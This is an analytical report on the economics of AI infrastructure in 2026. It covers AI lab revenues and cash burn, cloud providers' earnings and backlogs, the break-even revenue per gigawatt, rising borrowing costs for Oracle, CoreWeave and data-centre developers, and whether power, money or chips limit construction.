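Anthropic's adjusted margin leaves out pay in shares and about $2 billion of matched charitable donations. OpenAI's loss was 109% of its revenue, so it is probably an adjusted figure too. By these measures, Anthropic made about $2.5 billion in the quarter and OpenAI lost $10.9 billion.

The revenue figures aren't fully comparable either. The Russian article *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) reports that Anthropic counts all of its sales through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of its partner sales. The real gap in sales is therefore smaller than it appears in the table.

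Anthropic's net loss for the quarter was $23.3 billion, but nearly all of it came from notes that convert into shares. Those notes became more valuable as Anthropic's valuation rose, and accountants record that increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company. Its operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash over the first nine months of the year.

Commentators have also been too generous to Anthropic. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, called the company profitable, partly because of its $974 million operating income in the June quarter. A week later Anthropic added its September figures to the prospectus, including an operating loss of $567 million, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026).

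Anthropic's history is the best evidence that a lab with OpenAI's losses can recover. In 2025 it lost $8.06 billion on revenue of $4.59 billion, a worse ratio than OpenAI's today, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) puts its computing costs at 201% of revenue in the first half of 2025 and 55% in the same period of 2026. The share rose to 58% in the September quarter, mainly because Anthropic paid for about $5 billion of expensive short-term capacity.

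Most of that computing does not serve customers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that serving them cost $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, out of a total computing bill of $8.95 billion. (Kahn also reports $9.7 billion of computing and infrastructure for research. That is more than the whole bill, so it probably includes other research costs.)

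A lab could therefore become very profitable, but only briefly, if it stopped developing new models. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

### What the cloud companies earn

Growth in cloud computing sped up in the September quarter. The figures for AWS, Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud come from *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经 (Yicai). The last row combines the three companies' figures.

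| Cloud business | Revenue, July–September 2026, $ billion | Growth in a year | Operating profit, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 46.0 | 39% | 17.8 |
| Azure | 33.2 | 48% | – |
| Google Cloud | 30.7 | 103% | 11.1 |
| Together | 109.9 | 56% | – |

Part of Google Cloud's growth came from selling its TPU chips to other companies. These sales bring in money once, rather than over years as renting the chips would, so the growth is less dependable than it looks.

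Capital spending at Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet grew faster than their cloud revenue. Together they spent $175 billion in the quarter, about 85% more than a year earlier. Some of that pays for warehouses, search and other businesses, but cloud revenue will eventually have to grow faster than spending to pay for the building.

Companies also report a backlog, the value of services that customers have contracted for but not yet used. Microsoft's backlog reached $677 billion, up 73% in a year. That equals about five years of Azure revenue at the present rate, though the backlog also includes other products.

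### What one gigawatt has to earn

The cost of one gigawatt gives a rough break-even point. At the prices in the Anthropic deals, the chips cost $34.5 billion and the buildings $10.6 billion. A loan of C repaid in equal yearly amounts over n years at interest rate r requires a yearly payment of C × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ). The chip loans in the Anthropic deal have an average interest rate of about 6%. Borrowing for the buildings at 7.75% over 20 years means payments of $1.1 billion a year, and electricity costs another $0.7 billion a year.

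The calculation below assumes that a lab spends 60% of its revenue on computing, close to Anthropic's 58% in the latest quarter. The other 40% has to cover staff, sales and profit.

| Useful life of the chips | Chip payments, $ billion a year | All costs, $ billion a year | Revenue the lab needs, $ billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 12.9 | 14.7 | 24.5 |
| 4 years | 10.0 | 11.8 | 19.7 |
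| 5 years | 8.2 | 10.0 | 16.7 |
| 6 years | 7.0 | 8.8 | 14.7 |

If the chips last three years instead of six, the revenue needed rises by two-thirds. Other changes have much smaller effects. Using Epoch AI's higher building cost of $14 billion would add about $0.3 billion a year, and doubling the price of electricity would add $0.7 billion. The figures leave out maintenance and data centre staff, and they assume the chips are busy from the first day.

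Thomas estimates that a company renting out the gigawatt instead of using it might earn $10–12 billion a year in revenue. It would make a modest profit if the chips last six years and at best a small one if they last five, but it would lose roughly $3–5 billion a year if they last three.

The same arithmetic gives a rough revenue target for the industry. FactSet expects the five largest spenders to buy about $380 billion of computing equipment in 2026, enough for 11 GW at $34.5 billion per GW. If the chips last five years and all of them serve businesses like Anthropic's, customers would have to pay about $180 billion a year more than before. Each further year of building at this pace would add about another $180 billion to the annual target, until the old chips start to retire.

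Anthropic's annualised revenue has grown by $72 billion since the end of 2025, and OpenAI's by about $25 billion since February. Together, these increases are a little over half of what this year's equipment has to earn. But much of the equipment serves other purposes. Meta uses AI mainly to make its advertising more effective. Its revenue in the September quarter was about $13 billion (26%) higher than a year earlier, but nobody outside the company can tell how much of that increase came from AI.

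### A boom with two main customers?

Sceptics think this revenue is much less secure than it looks. Ed Zitron, who writes a newsletter critical of the AI industry, says in *The Hater's Guide To AI Debt (Part 1)* (2026) that Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon have added more than $1 trillion to their backlogs from Anthropic and OpenAI alone.

On this view, the value of the backlog depends on the labs' ability to keep raising money. The labs' customers can leave at short notice, the price of AI output is falling fast, and the chips will be out of date before the labs have paid for them. If one lab failed, the cloud companies would lose the contracts that justified their borrowing just as a glut of unwanted chips came onto the market.

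The prospectus supports only about $262 billion of the trillion. Anthropic has promised to spend about $121 billion on cloud computing from Google, $110 billion from Amazon and $31 billion from Microsoft, where it accounts for less than 5% of the backlog. The remaining $740 billion or so would have to come mostly from OpenAI, which has not yet published its accounts.

The labs matter a great deal to the cloud companies' growth but less to their current sales. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing in the September quarter. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026, an average of $12.5 billion a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

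If all of this money had gone to the three big cloud companies, it would have made up about a fifth of their cloud revenue and two-fifths of that revenue's growth over the year. The true shares are lower because the labs also rent from Oracle, CoreWeave and SpaceX.

Individual companies can depend heavily on one lab. Zitron calculates from Microsoft's disclosures that sales to OpenAI made up around 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue in its last fiscal year, though only a little over 7% of its total revenue. Losing OpenAI would badly damage Microsoft's AI business but would not threaten the company as a whole.

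Anthropic's customers are less concentrated. Its five largest provided about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and none provided more than 10%. In the September quarter, the top five provided 21%. More than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year. But most customers can leave easily. At the end of September, customers had committed to only $13.8 billion of future purchases, while Anthropic had promised its suppliers about $900 billion.

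### Can the labs pay what they have promised?

The $900 billion total is alarming but gives little indication of when the money is due. Yeni Şafak calculated that $417 billion of Anthropic's firm commitments equalled nearly 13 years of revenue, based on its sales in the first half of 2026. At October's annualised revenue, they equal about five years.

Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months to September 2027 and a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. After the first year, that averages about $117 billion a year. If computing continues to take 60% of revenue, Anthropic will need average revenue of about $195 billion a year from late 2027 to 2030, or 2.4 times its October level. Its revenue has grown that much in the past six months or so, but the company expects growth to slow, and it will probably sign more contracts.

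Anthropic also held $132 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and a share sale in November raised another $81.3 billion. Together, these would cover about three years of payments at the first year's rate, even with no revenue. Anthropic can also cancel some contracts. From 2027, it can end its lease of computing power from SpaceX with 90 days' notice, according to Muppidi and Hirsch in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*.

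To justify its share price, Anthropic will have to earn more than it needs to pay its suppliers. Before the prospectus came out, PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, estimated that a valuation of $965 billion required $345–450 billion of revenue in 2030. Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion at the end of its first day of trading.

The sceptics have a stronger case with OpenAI. It expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), and the 2027 figure assumes that revenue triples to $105 billion. If revenue were $50 billion instead and costs did not change, OpenAI would use up about $95 billion that year.

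OpenAI has more than $130 billion on its balance sheet, according to NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check*. That money would last about three years on OpenAI's own forecast, but less than a year and a half if it burns cash much faster than that. OpenAI is also raising $20 billion from investors, after first seeking $30 billion or more.

### Falling prices

Labs charge by the token, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word. The price of AI text processing fell 97%, from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in late 2026, according to Morningstar figures in Yeni Şafak. At the lower price, customers have to use 34 times as much AI to keep total spending the same.

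So far usage has grown faster than prices have fallen. On Bedrock, Amazon's service for using AI models from several companies, the number of tokens rose nearly 17-fold in a year, while spending by a group of 500 large customers rose nearly sevenfold. These figures cover different groups, but they suggest that revenue grew several-fold even though the price per token fell by about 60%.

Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September. It estimated that price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the June and September quarters, while total revenue rose by $5.4 billion. Malik Ahmed Khan of Morningstar thinks even a 90% price cut would not shrink total spending on AI if usage keeps growing at its current pace.

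Competition from cheaper models is the more serious threat. Open models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best commercial ones by about four months. In August, open models handled more than half of the text traffic on the developer platform Vercel, up from 13% in April, but Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the money spent there. Customers seem to use cheap models for routine work and pay more for difficult work, which supports a lab's revenue only while its models stay ahead.

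Usage might also stop growing because customers find that AI isn't worth the cost. In June, the consultancy Bain concluded from a survey of nearly 1,000 companies that "the value didn't arrive", according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Anthropic's sales still rose by almost half in the following quarter, and its existing customers were spending about nine times as much in September as a year earlier. Both findings can be true, because Bain asked companies about their gains and Anthropic measured their spending. But if the gains never arrive, spending will probably fall.

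### Ageing chips

The break-even table assumes that a chip earns the same amount every year, which is optimistic. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year. If older chips have to compete with new ones on price, their rent should fall by about 23% a year.

On that assumption, chips that last five years have to earn $12.6 billion per gigawatt in their first year instead of $8.2 billion. A six-year life reduces this only to $11.7 billion, because the rent in the sixth year is so small. Most of the money has to come early, so a delay in connecting the chips is even more harmful.

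The price of renting an AI chip for an hour has risen by about 30% in 2026. Anthropic is paying up to $15 billion a year for SpaceX's Colossus 1 site, which opened in 2024, and part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI thinks that price may include a large premium.

High rents are evidence against the sceptics only while computing power is scarce, a point FactSet made about older Nvidia chips. Under its five-year deal, Anthropic bears much of the risk that the chips lose value, because it has promised fixed payments.

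A power shortage could shorten how long a chip stays in use even while rents stay high, because an owner who can't get a larger grid connection may replace working chips early to get more computing from the same power.

### The bet on 2028

S&P Global Ratings generally assumes that hyperscalers' revenue will accelerate in 2028 while their capital spending grows more slowly. The cloud figures so far fit the assumption about revenue. Azure's growth rose from 43% to 48% in one quarter, and Microsoft expects 49–50% in the next. The AI labs' figures fit it less well. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47%, and OpenAI's annualised revenue has been flat since September.

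Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft will publish their 2028 spending plans early that year. If they still expect capital spending to grow faster than cloud revenue, the turning point will have slipped by at least a year. OpenAI's 2027 revenue should also be known by then. If it is much closer to $50 billion than to $105 billion, a large part of the cloud backlog will be in doubt.

Chip rents could give an earlier warning. If the rent on a given chip falls by much more than 23% a year, or the hyperscalers shorten the useful lives they assume in their accounts, the revenue needed from each gigawatt will rise towards the figure in the table's three-year row.

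## Are lenders and shareholders starting to hold spending back?

Lenders are already holding back the weaker borrowers. Since the summer of 2026, data centre developers and smaller cloud companies have had to pay interest of 10% or more, settle for smaller loans or postpone share sales. The hyperscalers can still raise tens of billions of dollars at a time, and none has said it cut spending because it could not raise the money. Oracle has come closest, by promising investors that it will limit how much more it raises.

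### How investors can limit a company that still wants to spend

A company's interest rate is the government's rate for the same term plus a credit spread, the extra that lenders charge for risk. Both parts have risen. The yield on ten-year US government bonds is a little over 5%, after its sharpest quarterly rise this century, according to The Business Times' *Market sell-off, rising rates test AI data centre deal boom* (2026). Bonds from highly rated technology companies yield about 6% on average, 1.4 percentage points more than a year ago, according to Bloomberg's *Wall Street’s AI Debt Machine Is Starting to Choke on Supply*.

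Higher interest rates alone do limited damage to a busy site. If a lab borrowed the whole cost of a gigawatt at 11%, instead of about 6% for the chips and 7.75% for the buildings, its yearly costs would rise from $10.0 billion to about $11.4 billion, assuming the chips last five years. The revenue it needs would rise from $16.7 billion to about $19 billion. A chip life of four years instead of five would do slightly more harm than the higher rate. But at 11%, a company that rents out the same gigawatt for $10–12 billion a year would probably lose its profit.

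Banks, insurers and funds also cap how much they lend to one company or industry, and above the cap they will not lend at any price. The head of technology lending at a large European bank told Bloomberg that the bank was close to its limit for the sector. Selling old loans to make room for new ones can take the bank five months.

In November, QTS, a large data centre operator owned by Blackstone, tried to sell $800 million of debt privately and raised about $300 million, according to Freedom Bunker's *First Junk, Now Investment Grade* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Some investors wanted more interest, and others could not buy more because QTS had already borrowed in that market several times. Blackstone was reluctant to pay much more because investors might then expect similar rates on its other companies' debt. Published spreads can therefore understate how hard it is to borrow, since they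 leave out the money that a borrower failed to raise.

QTS wanted the $800 million to replace five-year bank loans. Loans like these fall due on a fixed date, so a developer has to go back to lenders even if it stops expanding. For now the banks are keeping the loans, which leaves them less money to lend for new projects.

A falling share price makes it more expensive to raise money from shareholders. When Alphabet's shares fell 12.6% to $283.82 on 29 October, the number of shares it would have to sell to raise $10 billion rose from about 30.8 million to 35.2 million, which is only about 0.3% of the company. By the end of November, Oracle's shares had lost around 47% of their value in 2026, so it would have to sell nearly twice as many as in January to raise the same amount.

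### Two warnings from a rating agency

S&P Global Ratings' scale runs down from AAA, and BBB- is the lowest investment-grade rating. Lower ratings are called junk, and many institutions can hold only limited amounts of junk bonds.

S&P cut Oracle from BBB to BBB- on 9 July 2026. To keep the BBB rating, Oracle's debt could be no more than 4 times its annual earnings before interest, tax and depreciation, and S&P expected it to be about 4.5 times in the fiscal year to May 2027. Oracle had told investors that it would spend $90–95 billion that year, far above the $60 billion S&P had assumed. S&P therefore raised its forecast of Oracle's cash deficit from $24 billion to nearly $42 billion, as PPC Land (2026) reports.

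S&P's measure of Oracle's debt also includes $260 billion of leases that will begin between fiscal 2027 and 2029. OpenAI accounts for about half of Oracle's $638 billion backlog. If OpenAI could not pay, Oracle would still owe rent on the buildings and might have to lease them to someone else on worse terms.

S&P will consider another cut, to junk, if it expects leverage to stay above 4.5, which leaves Oracle almost no margin. Moody's and Fitch both rate Oracle one step higher, according to the German article *Oracle Anleihen* (2026), although Moody's has a negative outlook. The main bond indices combine the three agencies' ratings, so a cut by S&P alone would not remove Oracle from them and might have a limited effect.

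Bond traders are more pessimistic than the agencies. They can insure a bond against default with a contract called a credit default swap. In November 2025, five years of insurance on Oracle's debt cost 1.25% of the insured amount a year, below the record of 1.98% set in 2008, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Morgan Stanley warns Oracle its credit protection nearing record high* (2025). On 4 December 2026 the price was 3.85%, or $385,000 a year to insure $10 million, according to CNA's *Oracle's five-year CDS widens to new peak, bond yield hits record*.

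If lenders recovered 40% of their money in a default, a common assumption, 3.85 points would imply a default risk of about 6% a year, or roughly one in four over five years. The true risk is probably lower, because sellers of insurance want a profit and Morgan Stanley's analysts found that much of the demand came from banks hedging construction loans for sites that Oracle will rent.

S&P's warning to Meta was much milder. On 30 October it kept Meta's rating at AA-, three steps below the top, but changed the outlook from stable to negative, which means it could cut the rating within about two years. It forecast cash deficits of $39 billion in 2026 and $71 billion in 2027, and expected Meta to borrow to cover its entire 2028 shortfall, according to Reuters' *S&P Global revises Meta's outlook to 'negative' on AI spending* (2026). Meta's leverage was 0.1 in 2025 and could pass 1.0, the limit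 for its rating, as early as 2027.

S&P's 2026 forecast is hard to reconcile with Meta's own figures. Meta's free cash flow was minus $2.1 billion in the September quarter, and its spending forecast implies a shortfall of $11–22 billion in the next quarter. S&P may be counting some leases that Meta leaves out.

S&P expects Meta's capital spending to rise from $140 billion in 2026 to more than $225 billion in 2027, according to NDTV Profit's *Meta's Credit Rating Outlook Slashed To Negative* (2026). S&P also thinks Meta has fewer ways than its rivals to earn money from AI, a view a Meta spokesperson rejected. Meta's finance chief said the company would keep "investing aggressively".

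The hyperscalers' yearly earnings have so far grown by almost as much as their debt. Brill (2026) calculates in *Who pays for the AI revolution?* that they have added $365 billion of debt since the end of 2024, while their yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation have grown by $323 billion. Brill manages bond portfolios at the investment firm Invesco, which may own some of this debt.

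### What different borrowers pay

Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds on 29 October, during the worst week for technology shares. Orders peaked at $115 billion, 4.6 times the amount on offer, according to Smith, Mutua and Barbuscia in *Microsoft's $25 billion blowout bond puts it in AI winners' circle*.

The Microsoft and Alphabet spreads below come from the same article. The averages are Bank of America figures from Zeng's *AI Debt Risks Mount*. Oracle's spread comes from The Daily Upside's *Oracle Raises Another $20 Billion in Debt and Equity* (2026), and QTS's comes from Freedom Bunker. CoreWeave's spread is the 17.5% yield reported in *Oracle Anleihe* (2026), another German article, minus a government rate of about 5%.

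| Borrower | Debt | Spread over government bonds, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Investment-grade companies outside AI | average bond | 0.77 |
| Microsoft | new 40-year bond, October | 1.05 |
| Alphabet | existing 40-year bond, October | 1.33 |
| AI-related investment-grade companies | average bond | 1.48 |
| QTS | new 7-year private debt, November | 2.45 |
| Oracle | new 20-year bond, November | 3.35 |
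| CoreWeave | unsecured bonds, early December | about 12 |

Lenders usually want a larger spread for a longer loan, so QTS's rate on seven-year debt is worse than a direct comparison with the 40-year bonds suggests. Other developers pay more. Volta Infrastructure, a small cloud company, had to offer a yield above 11% on a $5 billion loan, and Bloomberg counted at least 18 data centre financings with yields of 10% or more.

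The gap between strong and weak borrowers has widened quickly. In the three months to early December, the median spread rose by 0.18 points for the large cloud companies, 0.30 for chip makers and 1.18 for data centre projects. It rose by 1.78 points for Oracle and 5.57 for CoreWeave.

Microsoft's success in selling bonds is weak evidence of how other companies would fare. It had not sold bonds in the American investment-grade market since 2017, so few funds were close to their limits on its debt. Microsoft is also one of only two listed American companies with the top rating from both Moody's and S&P. Even so, it paid a spread of 0.95 percentage points on its 30-year bonds, while the lower-rated Procter & Gamble paid 0.60 in the same week.

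Heavy demand for a bond may only mean that it pays a high interest rate. Oracle's $10 billion bond sale drew orders of up to $38 billion, almost as many relative to its size as Microsoft's, but at rates similar to those on junk bonds. The interest comes to about $776 million a year. If Oracle could borrow at a rate 2.3 points lower, the gap between the long Oracle and Microsoft bonds in the table, it would save about $230 million a year, or a quarter of a percent of what it plans to spend this fiscal year. Oracle can afford the higher rate as long as investors keep lending to it.

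### When funds already own too much

Bond indices give the most weight to the companies that borrow the most. AI-related bonds made up 2.73% of the American investment-grade index at the beginning of 2025 and 5.14% at the end of October 2026, according to Zeng. A $10 billion fund that copies the index would have increased its holding of AI-related bonds from $273 million to $514 million.

Index funds have to buy these bonds however risky their managers think they are, as the investment service Hargreaves Lansdown (2026) points out, which supports demand. Managers who choose their own bonds can refuse to buy them. A fund that limited AI-related debt to 5% of its holdings could have followed the index in 2025, but it would now have to buy less of each new bond than an index fund of the same size. More of the new debt would then go to investors who want a higher interest rate.

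Carlyle, a large private lender, thinks funds should set such limits now. In an October paper, it estimated that private credit could have to finance roughly $1 trillion of AI computing, more than half the money the industry manages, according to KSL's *CoreWeave's debt stress tests private credit's AI financing boom*. Private lenders still have money to lend, as direct-lending funds raised a record $129 billion in the first nine months of 2026. But their estimated lending fell 28% in the third quarter from a year earlier.

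Lenders are also reading contracts more closely. In September Oracle gave notice that it might defer payments on Jupiter, a New Mexico campus that a developer is building for OpenAI, because of power delays at the site. Lenders then raised the notice in talks about other projects, including SB Energy's campus in Ohio, according to Reuters' *Analysis-Oracle, Blue Owl project delay sends ripples through AI financing, sources say*. One hedge fund told Bloomberg that it had turned down a project because the customer could leave after a three-month delay. A late grid connection can therefore make it harder to borrow, even for other sites.

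### The October sell-off

Smaller companies ran into trouble first. In mid-October the yields on some CoreWeave bonds rose to 15–16%. Within about a week, the data-centre builders AirTrunk, Firmus and SB Energy cancelled or paused plans to sell shares to the public. Firmus had wanted to raise $5 billion and already had about $30 billion of debt.

The selling reached the largest companies at the end of October. Alphabet had the worst day in its history on 29 October, and its shareholders lost almost $500 billion, according to Financial Express' *$500 bn wiped out* (2026). The Nasdaq 100, a technology-heavy index of large companies, fell another 3.5% the next day. The index lost more than $2 trillion in October, according to Financial Express (2026).

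AI spending was only one reason for the fall in Alphabet's share price. The company's free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion, when investors had expected plus $2.7 billion. But search revenue grew 12%, below the 15% analysts expected, and the company recorded a large paper loss on its stake in SpaceX, according to International Business Times Australia's *10 Reasons Alphabet Stock Has Crashed* (2026).

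In July, Alphabet added $15 billion to the top of its spending forecast range, and its shares fell 7.1% the next day. Amazon raised its forecast by $20 billion that month, but investors welcomed its results because its cloud business was growing faster, according to NDTV Profit's *Amazon, Microsoft Double Down On AI Spending, Easing Chip Sector Concerns*. Shareholders seem to mind the size of the spending less than the lack of a visible return.

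### Has anyone cut spending for lack of money?

The table compares forecasts of 2026 capital spending before and after the October results. Meta's earlier range is calculated from Fitzgerald's combined total for the four largest spenders, and CoreWeave's figures come from dpa-AFX's *CoreWeave Reports Wider Q3 Net Loss* (2026).

| Company | Summer forecast, $ billion | Latest forecast, $ billion |
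|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 175 | 170 |
| Meta | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| CoreWeave | 35–39 | 37–39 |

Only Microsoft lowered its forecast, because of late deliveries, and its finance chief, Amy Hood, expected spending to speed up in the first half of 2027, according to Mint's *Strategic shift or temporary delay?* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *MSFT Stock Soars After Results* (2026) attributes an earlier cut in July, from $190 billion to $175 billion, to an accounting change. Microsoft raised the estimated life of its buildings from 15 years to 25, so more of its future leases will fall outside capital spending.

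These forecasts are weak evidence about the effect of the sell-off. All the companies except CoreWeave published them by 29 October, before the month's heaviest losses were over. Their 2026 orders were also largely fixed by then. If shareholders have led companies to change their plans, this is more likely to show in the 2027 forecasts.

On 28 October Oracle changed its plans for later years, promising to raise no more than $20 billion of additional money up to fiscal 2030, half in shares and half in debt, excluding refinancing. According to CNA's *Oracle eases AI spending worries with plan to turn cash flow positive* (2026), it expects capital spending to peak in fiscal 2027 and 2028 and free cash flow to exceed $30 billion in fiscal 2029. Its shares rose more than 8%, then fell 9% the following Monday, when Oracle started raising the money.

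The promise does little to limit spending this year because, with the $20 billion of shares it had already sold, Oracle will have raised $40 billion in fiscal 2027, about as much as the deficit S&P expects. It does limit what Oracle can build afterwards, unless someone else pays. Oracle (2026) expects supplier credit, advance payments and customer-provided hardware to reduce the cash it needs. If OpenAI supplies its own chips, for example, Oracle spends less but the site has just as much compute. Investors also have reason to doubt the promise, because Oracle had said in June that it did not intend to borrow more in 2026.

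CoreWeave is making similar arrangements. Its finance chief ruled out more unsecured borrowing by the parent company through 2027 at current yields, according to Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026). The company expects customers' advance payments and partners such as Nvidia to fund most of its 2027 spending. It expected to receive about $9 billion in advance payments and deposits within three months (CoreWeave, 2026). Its interest bill was $846 million in the September quarter, four times its operating income. If CoreWeave paid 16% on all of its roughly $47 billion of debt, interest would be $7.5 billion a year, more than twice the present rate. However, customer contracts back much of that debt, which carries a lower rate.

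Other plans did shrink, but money was rarely the only cause. OpenAI cut its planned infrastructure spending for this decade from $1.4 trillion to $600 billion. An analyst quoted in Tangermann's *OpenAI's Obsession With Data Centers Is Running Into Trouble* (2026) thought the company was responding to investors who disliked its reckless growth. OpenAI and Oracle also dropped a plan to expand the Abilene site from 1.2 GW to about 2 GW. TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center* lists financing problems, power delays and new demand forecasts among the reported reasons. OpenAI said it would put the capacity elsewhere.

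In August Nvidia cut a proposed guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio campus from as much as $250 billion to less than $120 billion, according to Patrizio (2026), *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center*. The clearest refusals by lenders involved much smaller sums. Prime Data Centers, an American developer, shelved a $500 million bond in Norway after investors rejected its terms, according to Bloomberg's *AI Borrowers Are Pushing a Niche Credit Market to Its Limits*. Pure Data Centres, a British developer, gave up a €1 billion bond sale and turned to banks.

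### How quickly lending can stop

American telecoms companies borrowed heavily in the late 1990s to build fibre-optic networks for internet traffic that took years to arrive. Winstar, which sold wireless broadband, relied on loans from its equipment supplier, Lucent. In April 2001 Lucent refused it a further loan of about $90 million, and Winstar filed for bankruptcy the same month.

Larger companies were also vulnerable. WorldCom had investment-grade ratings when it sold almost $12 billion of bonds in May 2001, then the largest corporate bond sale in American history. A year later the rating agencies cut it to junk. In June 2002 it admitted overstating its earnings by billions of dollars, and in July it went bankrupt. Capital spending by American telecoms companies roughly halved between 2000 and 2003.

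The networks survived, usually with new owners who had paid very little for them. Global Crossing had listed more than $22 billion of assets when it went bankrupt in January 2002, and Singapore Technologies Telemedia bought 61.5% of it for $250 million. Much of the fibre lay unused for years until internet traffic grew enough to need it. The old local telephone companies, which had steady income from customers, also survived. One of them, Verizon, later bought what was left of WorldCom.

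The largest AI spenders are more like the old telephone companies than like Winstar. Cash from the five hyperscalers' operations covered 97% of their capital spending in the first nine months of 2026. Without borrowing, they could still build at close to the present rate, but not at the pace they plan for 2027. AI chips are also in heavy use, unlike the fibre left idle after the telecom boom. CoreWeave reported that rents for its older Nvidia chips rose by 30–50% in one quarter.

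The smaller cloud companies and OpenAI are closer to Winstar, because they depend on suppliers and lenders until their revenue covers their costs. Their equipment would also be worth less to a buyer after a crash, because chips make up about three-quarters of the cost of an AI data centre and may last only three to six years, whereas fibre laid in 1999 was still useful 15 years later. The buildings and grid connections would keep their value for longer than the chips.

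Officials also worry about a sudden stop. AI became the top concern about the financial system around the time of the Federal Reserve's November 2026 report, and default insurance prices show some signs of the broad sell-off that Fed governor Michael Barr fears. In about a month, the cost of insuring against default rose by 76% for Nvidia, 49% for Broadcom and 44% for Amazon, according to UA.News' *CoreWeave bond yield exceeds 16%* (2026).

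Insurance on Nvidia's debt still cost only about 1.4 percentage points a year, compared with about 11 for CoreWeave's. Bloomberg reported in October that the damage was starting to spread to the wider credit market. But at the end of November, Brill put the average investment-grade spread at just under 0.8 points and saw no effect on companies outside AI.

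## Which shortage is holding back construction now?

A data centre needs power, chips, a finished building and money, and a shortage of any one of them can stop it. The binding constraint is the shortage that limits the pace of construction at a given moment. Easing it speeds up construction much more than easing any other shortage.

Suppose a company has chips arriving for 6 GW, power for 5 GW, halls for 5.5 GW and money for 7 GW. Power is the binding constraint, so the company can open only 5 GW and has to store 1 GW of chips. Another gigawatt of power would add only 0.5 GW, because the company would then run out of halls.

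Outsiders rarely see such figures, but they can ask what builders would buy more of if they could, what sits idle, and which price is rising. The answers should differ with the scarcest input:

| Scarcest input | What builders would try to get more of | What would sit idle | Which price would rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | generators and sites with a grid connection | chips in storage | generators and sites with power |
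| Money | loans, on almost any terms | sites with power, unsold chips | interest rates |
| Chips or memory | chips, ordered years ahead | halls with power but no chips | chips and memory |
| Construction | finished halls from outside developers | chips and grid connections | building costs and rents for halls |

Chip rents are harder to interpret. The hourly rent for a chip also covers the building and the electricity, so a higher rent means that computing capacity is scarce but doesn't show which input is short.

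Finished computing power is certainly scarce. By May 2026, Anthropic's subscribers were using up their limits faster at peak hours, and OpenAI had begun closing its video service, Sora, while use of its coding assistant surged, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them was growing 3.4-fold. At those rates, even if capacity were three times demand, demand would catch up in about a year.

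The demand estimate is very uncertain, and the supply estimate may be too high. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. If sales keep growing at that rate, the total stock of computing power will eventually grow no faster than that.

### Rival answers

CSIS called electricity "the most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity in 2025. It argued that developers' top concern is how soon a site can get power, far ahead of the price of power or land. It also said that hyperscalers could not get enough electricity to run the chips they already owned. Idle chips would be strong evidence of a power shortage, but CSIS did not count them, and it wrote before memory prices rose in 2026.

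Works in Progress agrees that electricity is the main bottleneck but argues that the country has enough energy. It blames the shortage on a slow queue for grid connections, which keeps finished projects and willing investors waiting. The magazine calculates that PJM's 2025 capacity bill would have been 63% lower if 30% of the renewable projects that had waited five years or more had been connected.

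It proposes auctioning places in a faster queue and making limited connections like those in Texas more attractive. Developers now seek full service for 87% of the capacity they request, because limited service disqualifies a plant from capacity payments.

The two positions are closer than they sound, since a developer without a grid connection cannot use the spare power available at midnight. They differ mainly on what would help. If CSIS is right, the country needs more plants that can run at the peak, and a faster queue will help only to the extent that such plants are waiting in it. Works in Progress reports that the Texas grid operator expects to fall short of demand in the summer of 2028, which supports CSIS. Even with quicker connection studies, many developers would still wait for turbines and transformers, which Hyperdimensional expects to stay scarce for several years.

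Epoch AI concluded from Anthropic's deals that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit. Brill, the Invesco bond manager, thinks the pace of building depends partly on whether debt investors remain willing to lend. He expects the hyperscalers' combined free cash flow to bottom out at about minus $200 billion in 2027.

Both can be right, because Epoch AI was describing the near term and Brill was describing a condition for construction to continue. If money were the limit for the whole industry, suppliers would have unsold chips and would be cutting prices. Instead, component prices have risen. Money does limit the weaker developers, who have had to shrink or abandon bond sales.

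### Memory and the other parts of a chip

An AI chip combines a processor with stacks of very fast memory, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A step called advanced packaging joins them on one base. In 2025, the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used more than 90% of the world's HBM and advanced packaging but only about 12% of its advanced processor manufacturing, according to Epoch AI.

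A designer who wants more processors can therefore outbid phone and computer makers for factory time. But almost nobody else buys HBM, so a designer who wants more of it has to wait for manufacturers to expand.

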